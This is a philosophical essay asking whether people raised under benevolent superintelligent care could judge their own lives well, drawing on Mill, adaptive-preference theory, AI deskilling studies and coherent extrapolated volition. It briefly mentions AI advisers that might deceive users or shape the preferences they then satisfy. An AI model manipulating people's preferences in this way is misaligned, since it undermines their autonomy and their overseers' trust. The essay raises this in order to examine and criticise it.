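Mill considered a similar arrangement in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People often said that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill replied that such a monarch would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good, then granted this for the sake of argument. The result, he wrote, would be a man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

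Mill would have expected very few wards to be like Asha. He thought only someone with "a very unusual taste for intellectual exercise" would take the trouble to think when it would have no outward effect. A few scholars might study for pleasure, and everyday business would exercise some practical ability within a narrow range, but most people would turn to their material interests and private amusements. He thought their feelings would shrink too, because "the food of feeling is action", and someone who has nothing to do for his country will not care for it.

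This is a prediction about psychology, and it may be too gloomy. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still spend years studying openings. But chess players have human opponents to beat, and most learned to concentrate at schools that prepared them for work. Their example does not show how many people would study hard if nobody had ever needed them to.

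Mill also argued that a despot who educated his people properly would undermine his own rule, because any education that aims at making people "other than machines" eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions. His example was the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whom the Jesuits had taught. If he was right, a generation like Asha's would ask to make its own decisions again. However, the Jesuits' pupils could believe that people would govern themselves at least as well as the king did, while Asha knows that patients would die if she took over from the AI. She might still want to govern herself, but she would have to accept those deaths.

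Some of Mill's other warnings do not apply to superintelligent care as described. He expected a passive nation to fall to a foreign conqueror or a worse ruler, and thought the mild despotism of Augustus had prepared the Romans to submit to Tiberius. Assuming that the guardian stays benevolent and protects its wards rules out these dangers. But it does not answer his claim about character, that people's minds would be "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication of their own energies". If he is right, the wards' consent is partly a product of the arrangement and cannot be independent evidence in its favour.

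### The first generation

People who had lived as adults both before the care began and under it would come closest to Mill's description of a competent judge. Suppose Joan is a forty-year-old nurse when the care begins. At sixty she remembers night shifts and patients who asked for her by name, and she has also had twenty years of ease.

Her verdict is hard to interpret because so much changed at once. The care took away her responsibility for patients, but also her debts, her bad back and her fears for her sick son. If she prefers her new life, she may just be glad that her son is well. To find out what she thinks of responsibility, we would have to offer a third arrangement, in which the AI still provides food and medicine but people run their own schools, courts and councils. Suppose 100 people have lived in all three ways. If 95 prefer full care to the old life, this shows mainly that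 they are glad to be rid of poverty and disease. If 70 of them prefer the third arrangement to full care, that is much better evidence of whether they miss making decisions.

Unlike Nora, who went back to the piano, Joan has also moved in only one direction. She came to the care with an adult's habits, so she knows what it is like to retire into it but not to grow up in it. Once her generation has died, whether there is still a fact about which life is better will depend on whether the judges' preference makes a life better or is only evidence that it is.

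### Wards with enlarged faculties

In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that technology could give people posthuman capacities, and that having them could be very good for people. He calls a capacity posthuman if it greatly exceeds what anyone could reach today without new technology. He discusses three: the capacity to stay healthy and active, the capacity to think, and the capacity to enjoy life and respond to it emotionally.

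In an earlier essay, "Transhumanist Values" (2003), Bostrom compared us with chimpanzees, who cannot understand what it is like to be human. He also drew on David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, there may be great goods that nobody alive wants because nobody is acquainted with them.

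Mill's argument also applies to people with greater faculties than ours. If they told us that their music was far better than Mozart's, we would know only our own side of the question. Those of them who had grown up with ordinary minds would know both sides, but they might not be able to enjoy both, just as most adults remember loving picture books but can no longer be absorbed in one. As with becoming a vampire in L. A. Paul's example, the change that let them know the new life may also have caused them to prefer it. The superintelligence caring for them may have chosen their new tastes as well. Even if their verdict were trustworthy, it would show only that enlarged faculties make for a better life, not that someone with an ordinary mind should do more mathematics.

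Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people could do in a "solved world", where technology has made human effort unnecessary. Machines would replace paid work and could remove the practical reason for many leisure activities. If a pill could make people fit and a device could teach them Greek, nobody would need to exercise or study. Bostrom thinks such a life could still contain great pleasure, rich experience, activities pursued for their own sake, artificial purposes, and traditions that give people a part to play.

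Enlarged wards might therefore use their higher faculties more than anyone does now, on things nobody needs. If using those faculties is part of a good life, these wards and Asha have plenty of that part. Critics of the care would then have to object that these wards do not govern their own lives, which is closer to what Mill wrote about the guided man in *On Liberty*. The complaint that faculties go unused applies mainly to the untrained wards.

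### What happens to skills when people rely on AI

Joan will be a competent judge at sixty only if she can still enjoy the activities she used to do. People usually need some skill to enjoy a demanding activity, so it matters whether they keep their skills once a machine does the work. Nobody has lived under superintelligent care, but researchers have begun to study people who use much weaker systems.

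The study that has caused most concern is by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose figures appear in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The procedures were not randomly assigned, so a change in the kinds of patients or in the season could account for some of the difference.

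A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
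| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients and other factors, Pedersen and colleagues found that only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. They suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using the AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may disappear once people stop using it. That is possible, but their trial could have missed a loss of skill because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

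These doctors could examine a bowel before the AI arrived, just as Joan could already nurse. A ward who grows up under the AI's care has to acquire her abilities while it is there. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing capabilities from forming new ones, and argues that current data on AI use reveal much more about the first. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

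In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to complete two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, those who had used AI scored about 50 per cent on average and the others about 65 per cent. The AI users finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

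The AI users' scores depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of these, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. In the other three, people asked about concepts or made sure they understood the code, and the averages ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. The programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. Even so, the result suggests that growing up with a very capable AI need not leave people untrained, though much would depend on whether the AI explained things or simply did them.

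AI seems to have helped people learn in one study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained doctors performed better in their later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference.

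### How people rate conversations that may weaken their judgement

A judge also has to form her own opinion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's words unchanged. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and how to live.

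In a separate collection of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got approving ratings more often than average. Sharma and colleagues say this may show a conflict between what users like at the time and what is good for them later. Some users expressed regret about messages the AI had drafted for them, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

A critic of superintelligent care can use this as a warning that people may approve of help that weakens their judgement. But Sharma and colleagues also mention another explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer. These users had made decisions for themselves all their lives and had now tried leaving some to an AI. If they still preferred to let the AI decide after thinking it over carefully, Mill would have to count that in favour of such care. However, an approving click at the end of a conversation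 doesn't show that a user has thought carefully, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues worry about the loss of skills that people need to see their situation accurately, know what they value and act on it. They do not regard every lost skill as a loss of power over one's life. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants with satellite navigation. A competent judge also needs the skills they worry about, but she could forget celestial navigation and still compare two lives well.

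All of these findings come from conditions very different from a whole upbringing. The programmers used the assistant for at most 35 minutes, and the doctors had years of education before any AI helped them. The systems also made mistakes, so users had a reason to stay alert that wards would lack. And the studies of doctors and programmers measured performance, not enjoyment. A doctor could find fewer polyps and still enjoy medicine as much as ever, and Mill kept working competently when he had stopped enjoying anything.

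### Adaptive preferences

Even if the wards kept their abilities, they might have come to like their life only because they had no other. An adaptive preference is one formed or changed by the narrowness of the options a person has had. Jon Elster made the idea prominent in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster pointed out that a utilitarian who goes by the fox's present wants will think the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. A government could then satisfy people by offering them so little that they stopped wanting more.

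Elster contrasted the fox's unconscious adjustment with "character planning", in which people deliberately try to change what they want. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn attributes the difference to covert influence. The fox dislikes the grapes because they are out of reach, but this works only if he doesn't know that is the reason. Someone who decides to stop wanting a larger house because she can't afford one knows why she is doing it, and the decision is her own.

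The fox is more like Joan than like the untrained wards. Joan once wanted to be useful, and now that nobody needs her, she may tell herself that usefulness was overrated. The untrained wards never wanted what they lack. An honest AI could tell them that they like an easy life partly because they have known nothing else. If they understood this and still liked their life, the influence on their preferences would no longer be covert, but they would still have no experience of the alternative.

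Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use adaptation to explain why people in terrible conditions may not complain. Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about it until they learned about their rights through a government programme. She concludes that a government should look at what people are able to do and be, not only at how satisfied they are.

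In these cases there is evidence of harm apart from anyone's preferences. A doctor can detect malnutrition in a woman who says she feels well. The wards are healthy, well fed and safe, so a doctor would find nothing wrong with them. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes practical reason and control over one's political environment, and wards would lack some of these. But citing the list does not settle whether they are worse off for lacking them.

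Serene Khader gives a perfectionist account, on which a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it is incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions that did not support such flourishing, and would probably change if conditions improved. A woman's preference for giving her daughters less food than her sons may qualify. The preferences of wards who have health, company and endless entertainment do not obviously qualify, unless basic flourishing includes using the higher faculties or governing oneself. If we define flourishing to include these, we can discount the wards' contentment, but only by assuming what Mill was trying to prove.

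Rosa Terlazzo's account relies on autonomy instead. She asks whether a preference has survived reflection in light of valuable alternatives. An untrained ward's love of ease fails this test because she has never had anything else to consider. Asha's preference for the cello over games may pass it. The test requires us to judge which alternatives are valuable, but not to say that an easy life is bad. Its conclusion is therefore limited, since an unexamined preference may still be for what is best for the person, just as a child who has only ever eaten vegetables may be right to like them.

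David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them. If he is right, a guardian's benevolence matters, because a ward who has been treated fairly is in a different position from a wife whose husband has taught her to expect nothing. One could reply that making all of someone's important decisions from birth is itself an injustice, but that would need a separate argument.

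Enoch also distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. People have one kind when their lives fit their deepest commitments, and the other when they have the last word on what happens to them. A contented ward could have the first without the second. Enoch thinks an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, and gives the example of a person who lives in the only place that was ever an option for him. Enoch therefore has a reason to think the wards lack something, even if they came by their preferences fairly.

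Other philosophers doubt that adaptation explains as much as this literature suggests. H. E. Baber argued in 2007 that most people who put up with bad conditions have ordinary preferences and poor options. A labourer who accepts low wages without protest may still want better pay, and would take it if offered. Uma Narayan made a similar point about women in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. They know what they lose by following these customs, and what reputation and support they would lose by giving them up. On this view, people in such conditions need better options, and it is a mistake to call their minds deformed.

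This doubt helps us check claims about the wards. If they would accept real responsibility as soon as the AI offered it, they were only making the best of the options they had. If they refused, Baber's explanation would not apply, because they would have the better option available. We would then have to ask whether they knew enough about responsibility to refuse it sensibly.

### Mill on a character formed under dependence

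Mill faced a similar problem in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Defenders of men's power over women said that women accepted it and were suited to it by nature. Mill replied that many women did not accept it, and that thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. He argued that those who seemed content had learned from their earliest years that women should submit and live for others. He called women's supposed nature "an eminently artificial thing", and compared it to a tree that men had kept partly in a hothouse and partly in the snow, and then supposed had grown that way by itself.

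In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill said that nobody could know what women would want if they were free, and that there was no way to find out "but by trying". The same reasoning suggests that a ward's love of ease tells us little about human nature, because nobody has seen how she would have turned out had she been raised differently. It also gives us no grounds for claiming that she secretly longs for responsibility.

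The comparison is imperfect because husbands had an interest in keeping their wives submissive, and Mill thought they had used "the whole force of education" to do so, whereas a benevolent AI would gain nothing from submissive wards. But its care would still shape their character, whatever its motives, so their character would still be a poor guide to what they might have become. Mill also thought that looking up to another person makes complete sincerity difficult, since people show the side of themselves they think the other would like to see. A grateful ward might similarly hesitate to tell her guardian that she felt useless.

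Mill was not always so careful about consent. In *On Liberty*, he condemned Mormon polygamy but held that the state should not intervene, because the women had entered the marriages voluntarily. Enoch criticises Mill for treating the women's consent as decisive without asking how their wills had been formed, though he does not say that Mill reached the wrong conclusion.

### Whether we can discount the wards' contentment

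Mill's test can exclude the opinions of untrained wards without assuming that their life is bad, provided that it excludes all of them. If 990 of 1,000 untrained wards say that the care is best and 10 say that it is not, dismissing the 990 and listening to the 10 would beg the question.

The wards know whether they enjoy their days, and for a hedonist this is important evidence about how well their lives go. But they cannot tell us whether they would have enjoyed another life more, or found it better in kind, so we can discount their ranking of the two lives without dismissing their contentment.

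To get a ranking, the AI could educate a random selection of wards and give half of them ten years of real responsibility followed by ten of full care, while the other half did the reverse. If most of them ended up wanting the responsibility, their earlier contentment would seem to have come from ignorance. If most returned gladly to full care while still able to enjoy both lives, a follower of Mill would have to accept that result too. But to give people real responsibility, the AI would have to let them make serious mistakes, and a benevolent guardian may be unwilling to let patients die from their doctors' errors.

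### The same objection applied to us

The argument about ignorance applies equally to people alive now. None of us grew up under superintelligent care, so if we say we would hate it, we too know only our own side of the question. Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that experience cannot have decided between two courses when people have tried only one. He was answering those who defended men's rule by appealing to experience, but he admitted that equality of the sexes also rested only on theory. By the same standard, our confidence that a life without responsibility would be empty rests only on theory.

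Our esteem for effort may also be an adaptive preference. For almost all of history, people had to work hard or go hungry. Parents had good reason to teach their children that work is noble and idleness shameful, and people who could not escape toil would have found it easier to bear if they believed it made them better. Like the fox with the grapes, they may have scorned an easy life because they could not have one. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would largely solve the problem of scarcity, but he expected people to find leisure difficult because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy".

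A defender of superintelligent care can therefore reply that if we have reason to distrust the wards' preference because of its origin, we have the same reason to distrust our own.

Scarcity explains some of our values better than others. It can easily explain why people praise a farmer for getting up at five, but it is less obvious how it could explain a love of poetry or pure mathematics, which do not help anyone get food. Many of the philosophers who praised contemplation, including Aristotle, thought it required leisure and lived in societies where other people did the work. This favours Mill's higher pleasures but not the belief that life needs serious responsibility, which scarcity could well have produced. However, people may have admired poetry and mathematics partly because only the rich had time for them.

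We also have some experience of benevolent care. As children, most of us had parents who met our needs and made the important decisions, and few adults would want to go back to that permanently. But childhood is a poor model of superintelligent care, because parents make many mistakes and prepare their children for an independence that the wards would never need.

In 1930, Keynes suggested looking at the rich, who had already escaped the need to work. He called them an advance guard and thought that most of them had failed disastrously to find a good way to live. This was only his impression, but if it was correct, they may have been unhappy because leisure is bad for people, or because they had grown up among people who despised idleness and had learned to be ashamed of it. We could begin to separate these explanations by studying people with inherited wealth in societies that differ in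 how much they admire work. If idle heirs are miserable only where their neighbours look down on them, shame is probably the cause. If they are equally restless everywhere, and often take up difficult work that nobody asked of them, scarcity is a weaker explanation of why people value effort.

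## Other sources of a verdict when few people know both kinds of life

Idle heirs could tell us something about leisure, but even they grew up in a world that depended on most people working. To judge an upbringing under superintelligent care, we need other evidence, which might come from records left by the first generation, from wards who spend years outside the care, or from the superintelligence's own predictions. Each of these sources falls short of at least one of Mill's requirements. He wanted judges who know both lives, can enjoy both equally, observe themselves well and set aside any feeling that they ought to prefer one.

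### Testimony from people who remembered

Joan, the nurse who was forty when the care began, could leave a diary. She would be a good witness by Mill's standards if she wrote it while she could still enjoy both her old work and her new ease. A ward who reads it a century later meets none of Mill's conditions for judging nursing, but can still learn what Joan concluded, just as someone who has never stayed at a hotel can learn from a review that it is noisy.

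She may believe Joan and still not care. Mill had a similar experience during his crisis. The people he most respected had told him that working for the good of mankind was the surest source of happiness, and he agreed with them. But the introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion* quotes his remark that to "know that a feeling would make me happy if I had it" did not give him the feeling. Testimony could likewise persuade the wards that nursing was the better life without making any of them want to be nurses.

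Joan could also be wrong. In *On Liberty* Mill called other people's customs "presumptive evidence" of what their experience had taught them, but he warned that their experience may have been too narrow, that they may have misinterpreted it, or that their conclusions may not suit someone of a different character. Joan knew the care only as an adult, and a ward who has never had to work may differ from her considerably.

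The surviving diaries may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people in the first generation prefer the care and 300 miss their old lives. If one in twenty of the contented people and one in five of those who miss their old lives keep a diary, later readers will find 35 diaries in favour of the care and 60 against it. To avoid this, someone would have to ask all 1,000 people the same questions while they were alive.

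Later readers can test a witness on matters they know about. Asha, the educated ward, plays the cello. If a diarist describes accurately how dull scales are and how it feels to finally get through a whole suite, Asha has some reason to trust the diarist about night shifts too. Untrained wards, who play no instrument, could not make this check.

### Years outside the care

Mill wanted "different experiments of living", so that the worth of different ways of life "should be proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try them". Suppose the AI leaves a valley to people who run their own clinic, farms and courts, and its wards may live there for ten years from the age of twenty. Those who come back still able to enjoy both lives are as close to Mill's judges as anyone raised under the AI's care can be.

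They would be volunteers, though, and probably more adventurous than the wards who stayed at home. The AI could choose people at random instead, but then they would not be trying the valley by their own choice. Either way, they would know that the AI was nearby. A doctor in the valley who loses a patient knows that she could have sent him over the hill to be cured, so her responsibility is real but differs from that of a doctor who had nowhere to send him.

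In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) reads experiments in living as tests of conceptions of the good. Her main example is Mill's own life. Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* that James Mill performed the experiment on his son, who could reject Bentham's theory because he had a breakdown for which it offered no remedy. On Anderson's account, a better conception of the good must give the person a self-understanding he finds compelling and explain both his breakdown and his recovery.

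This test requires an explanation as well as a preference, but it does not require anyone to have lived two complete lives. It also suits the wards unusually well. Mill recalled in *Crisis In My Mental History*, a chapter of his *Autobiography*, that he had "entirely identified" his own happiness with reforming the world, and that he broke down when he imagined all his reforms complete. The wards live in a world with little left to reform. A ward who learned from childhood that happiness consists in ease, but who is miserable at twenty and recovers by nursing in the valley, has evidence against what she was taught.

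But a hedonist could say that she simply enjoys nursing, just as Mill simply enjoyed Wordsworth. And most wards might never have a crisis. Anderson's test works by explaining a predicament, so it hardly applies to them. We would need some other way to tell whether their upbringing had succeeded or had only kept them from noticing what it lacked.

### What a ward would want if she knew both lives

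A superintelligence might spare people the ten years in the valley by working out what they would prefer if they had spent them there. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure of this kind as a first instruction for a superintelligence, to help people find out what they wanted it to do. He was not trying to rank ways of life, but the procedure resembles a computer simulation of a panel of Mill's judges.

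Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The AI Yudkowsky proposes would extend this reasoning to harder questions. It would use a detailed model of a person's mind to work out what she would want if she "knew more, thought faster", were more like the person she wished to be, and had developed further in the company of other people. It would then compare the results for everyone and act only where they agreed.

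The AI would also estimate how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how much they contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. Mill let the majority decide, but Yudkowsky thinks that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

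The result depends on whose mind the AI starts with. In a later example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say how to program one. Yudkowsky accepts that Fred would probably write different programs depending on how his life went after today. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large, randomly filled board in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game, could end up empty. Even with more knowledge and more time to think, the two men might still want different things.

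According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, the AI should start from the people who exist when it runs the procedure. The verdict on the care could therefore depend on the date, because in the first year the AI would start with people like Joan, who already value being needed, and three generations later it would start with people whom nobody has ever needed.

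The order of the imagined experiences matters too. If the AI imagines Milo, an untrained ward, spending ten years as a surgeon and then ten at leisure, he may find the leisure empty. If it imagines the leisure first, he may learn to love unhurried days and resent the operating theatre. A real person can live through only one of these histories, but the AI can imagine both, and many others, to see how much the order changes his verdict. If he prefers surgery after some histories and leisure after others, somebody has to decide how much each history should count. Sobel's and Rosati's objections to a fully informed adviser therefore apply to an extrapolated Milo as well.

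Yudkowsky would count this disagreement as spread. In a comment quoted on Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote that where a person's wishes could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. He also gave more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its positive advice. But Milo's distant selves might warn him both against a life of ease and against ten years of other people's emergencies. The AI would then do well to keep both lives open to him, but that would not tell us which is better.

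### Whether the superintelligence could judge for itself

A model of Milo detailed enough to enjoy surgery would meet Mill's requirement that a judge be acquainted with both pleasures. It might also be a person, created to answer a question and then switched off. With a cruder model, the AI would only be predicting what Milo would say, and nobody would have experienced either pleasure.

Such predictions could still be good evidence. A tone-deaf analyst at a record company might predict very reliably which of two recordings musicians will prefer, if she has studied enough of their past choices. We could trust her because the musicians can confirm that she is right. A superintelligence could build a similar record with people like Nora, who gave up the piano for a bakery and later went back. But nobody can grow up both under the care and outside it, so nobody could confirm the AI's predictions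 about whole upbringings. Even if it were right about 99 in 100 people like Nora, we would not know how often it was right about upbringings.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The systems could identify values such as human dignity when matching statistical patterns was enough, but they failed in ambiguous situations that required understanding causes and intentions. Those models are long out of date, and a superintelligence would presumably pass. But it could understand exactly why Milo wanted something without ever having enjoyed a sonata or a nap itself.

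On the evidential reading, never having had the pleasures does not disqualify a superintelligence, because someone can report accurately on pleasures they have never had. On the constitutive reading, a perfect prediction of what human judges would prefer might be all we need, but the AI's own ranking would not count unless it had enjoyed both lives. If a superintelligence does have pleasures, they may be so unlike Milo's that we can learn little about his from them.

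### When the guardian raises the judges

The guardian will have influenced whichever source we use. It educates the wards, decides who may live in the valley, stores the diaries and builds the model of Milo, even though the arrangement being judged is its own.

Schliesser describes an early case of the same problem. Robert Owen, a cotton manufacturer and later a famous socialist, presented his mill village at New Lanark as an experiment in *A New View of Society* (1813–1816). He housed and schooled his workers, and the village made him a lot of money. But Owen regarded the experiment as a test of his social principles, and Schliesser points out that the villagers' children learned those principles from a very early age. Owen could have measured profits without relying on the villagers' opinions. If he had asked whether they preferred the life he had designed, he would have been asking people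 he had taught to approve of it.

An honest guardian has the same difficulty, because it must bring children up in some way. Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to trust a large majority only if the judges' errors are independent. If a shared upbringing makes the judges all right or all wrong together, the panel is no more reliable than one judge, and its near-unanimity adds no evidence.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help to form the preferences they serve. They draw on research showing that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the probabilities are the same. So asking the wards what they want may change what they want. Under the care, the AI also sets the conditions of the wards' early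 lives, and Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect such conditions.

The experiments on wording concern much smaller decisions than how to live, so they do not show that an AI could make people prefer anything at all. Kanwal and Tran want AI's influence to leave people's preferences coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. That is a better aim than satisfying whatever desires the AI has produced, but the wards would be reflecting with minds the AI had trained.

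Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it unclear what it means to align an AI with someone's preferences once those preferences change. The guardian could raise Milo to love either ease or surgery and then provide it, satisfying preferences it had caused. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. We do not let a trustee rule on complaints about herself, and a similar standard might require the guardian to hand the trial to somebody else. But the standard would not specify how that person should have been brought up.

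Having several guardians would help more. Schliesser discusses the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who treats experiments in living as collective and continuing, and reads Mill as saying that we are on firmer ground when fewer people share one conception of the good. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly want many centres of oversight for AI. If wards raised by ten different guardians all preferred the valley, no single guardian's teaching could explain it. The guardians would have to be really different, though, since ten copies of one system would be no better than one.

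### Sunstein's Choice Engines

A milder form of this problem could arise long before anyone lives under superintelligent care. In *Liberal AI*, Cass Sunstein (2026), a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, defends Choice Engines, AI systems that help people choose well while preserving their freedom of choice. He thinks such systems can respect autonomy while correcting for ignorance and bias, including habits that harm people's future selves. He admits that self-interested or badly informed people might misuse them and that some of the systems might deceive their users, so he wants legal safeguards.

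Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that even an honest Choice Engine is dangerous. The engine steers a person towards what she would choose if she were well informed and unbiased, but it has to decide what counts as a bias. Someone who eats sensibly all day and then eats a lot at ten at night may lack self-control, or she may like late suppers. If the engine treats the suppers as a bias and she follows its advice for years, she may come to want what it recommends. Its model of her will then look accurate, partly because its advice has changed what she wants.

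The essay adds that the more often the engine is right, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice people get in judging for themselves. It cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work and 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. The study is evidence that people can lose practice at solving problems, but it does not show that they lose the ability to tell what they want.

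Friends and teachers also shape the standards people later use to judge their advice, and nobody concludes that advice always threatens freedom. A Choice Engine is different if nearly everyone uses the same one, because there may then be few people whose preferences developed without it.

Sunstein has reason to take this seriously, since he shares Mill's enthusiasm for experiments. A description of his book on liberalism for Stanford Law School's *Publius Symposium with Professor Cass Sunstein* calls "experiments of living" a central idea. But an engine that steers people away from choices they will probably regret will also steer them away from many experiments, and other people could have learned from both the failures and the successes. Sunstein could let the engine recommend an occasional gamble, but the engine would then be choosing which experiments people try.

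### Two fair schools with opposite verdicts

Even a guardian that wants an impartial verdict has to decide what an impartial upbringing is. Suppose it raises 2,000 children in two schools. The first school's teachers believe that people can choose freely only if they practised something difficult before easy pleasures became a habit. They require every child to learn mathematics, first aid and an instrument, and they allow little entertainment before sixteen. The second school's teachers believe that a choice is free only if no adult has pushed the child either way. They offer the same lessons but make them optional.

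As adults, all the pupils spend ten years in the valley and ten under full care, half of them in each order. Examiners then exclude everyone who cannot enjoy both lives, without asking which they prefer. The results are:

| School | Pupils | Able to enjoy both lives | Prefer the valley | Prefer the care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice first | 1,000 | 800 | 560 | 240 |
| Free choice | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 300 |

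Seventy per cent of the first school's judges prefer the valley, and 60 per cent of the second school's prefer the care. Teachers at the first school will say that the second school's pupils never learned to enjoy effort properly, while teachers at the second will say that the first school's pupils absorbed a prejudice in favour of effort.

Adding the two panels gives the valley a majority of 760 to 540. But if the guardian had sent 400 children to the first school and 1,600 to the second, the same proportions would have given the care a majority of 576 to 544. The guardian could therefore reverse the verdict by changing the number of places in each school, without misleading any child.

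On the evidential reading, we can ask which school produces better judges. The examiners could ask the pupils to predict how much they will enjoy each coming year and see whose predictions are more accurate. If pupils from the second school regularly enjoy the valley more than they expected, they have probably been underestimating it. However, this would test how well they judge the amount of enjoyment, and Mill's claim was about quality.

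The constitutive reading offers no such check. We could say that the better life for each school's pupils is the one they were raised to prefer, but then the guardian could make the care better for future children by closing the first school. If we insist on a single ranking for everyone, we have to choose one upbringing as the standard, and the judges cannot make that choice because they disagree about it.

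### Doing without judges

Perfectionists can avoid the problem by looking at how much the wards reason, imagine and decide, whatever they prefer. The guardian could not improve the result by teaching them to like the care. A perfectionist's own upbringing would still affect which capacities he thinks are central to human life, but other people can at least examine his arguments.

A welfarist who accepts perfectionism about well-being can do the same, but he would lose two things that Mill's judges offered him, a way to persuade people who disagree and a way to find out that he was wrong.

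Suppose Asha spends ten years in the valley, enjoys them, and then goes home for good because she prefers life under the care. A follower of Mill would have to treat her choice as evidence about what is good for people like her. A perfectionist may say that she has made herself worse off, but the only reason he can give is that she has decided to use some of her faculties less.
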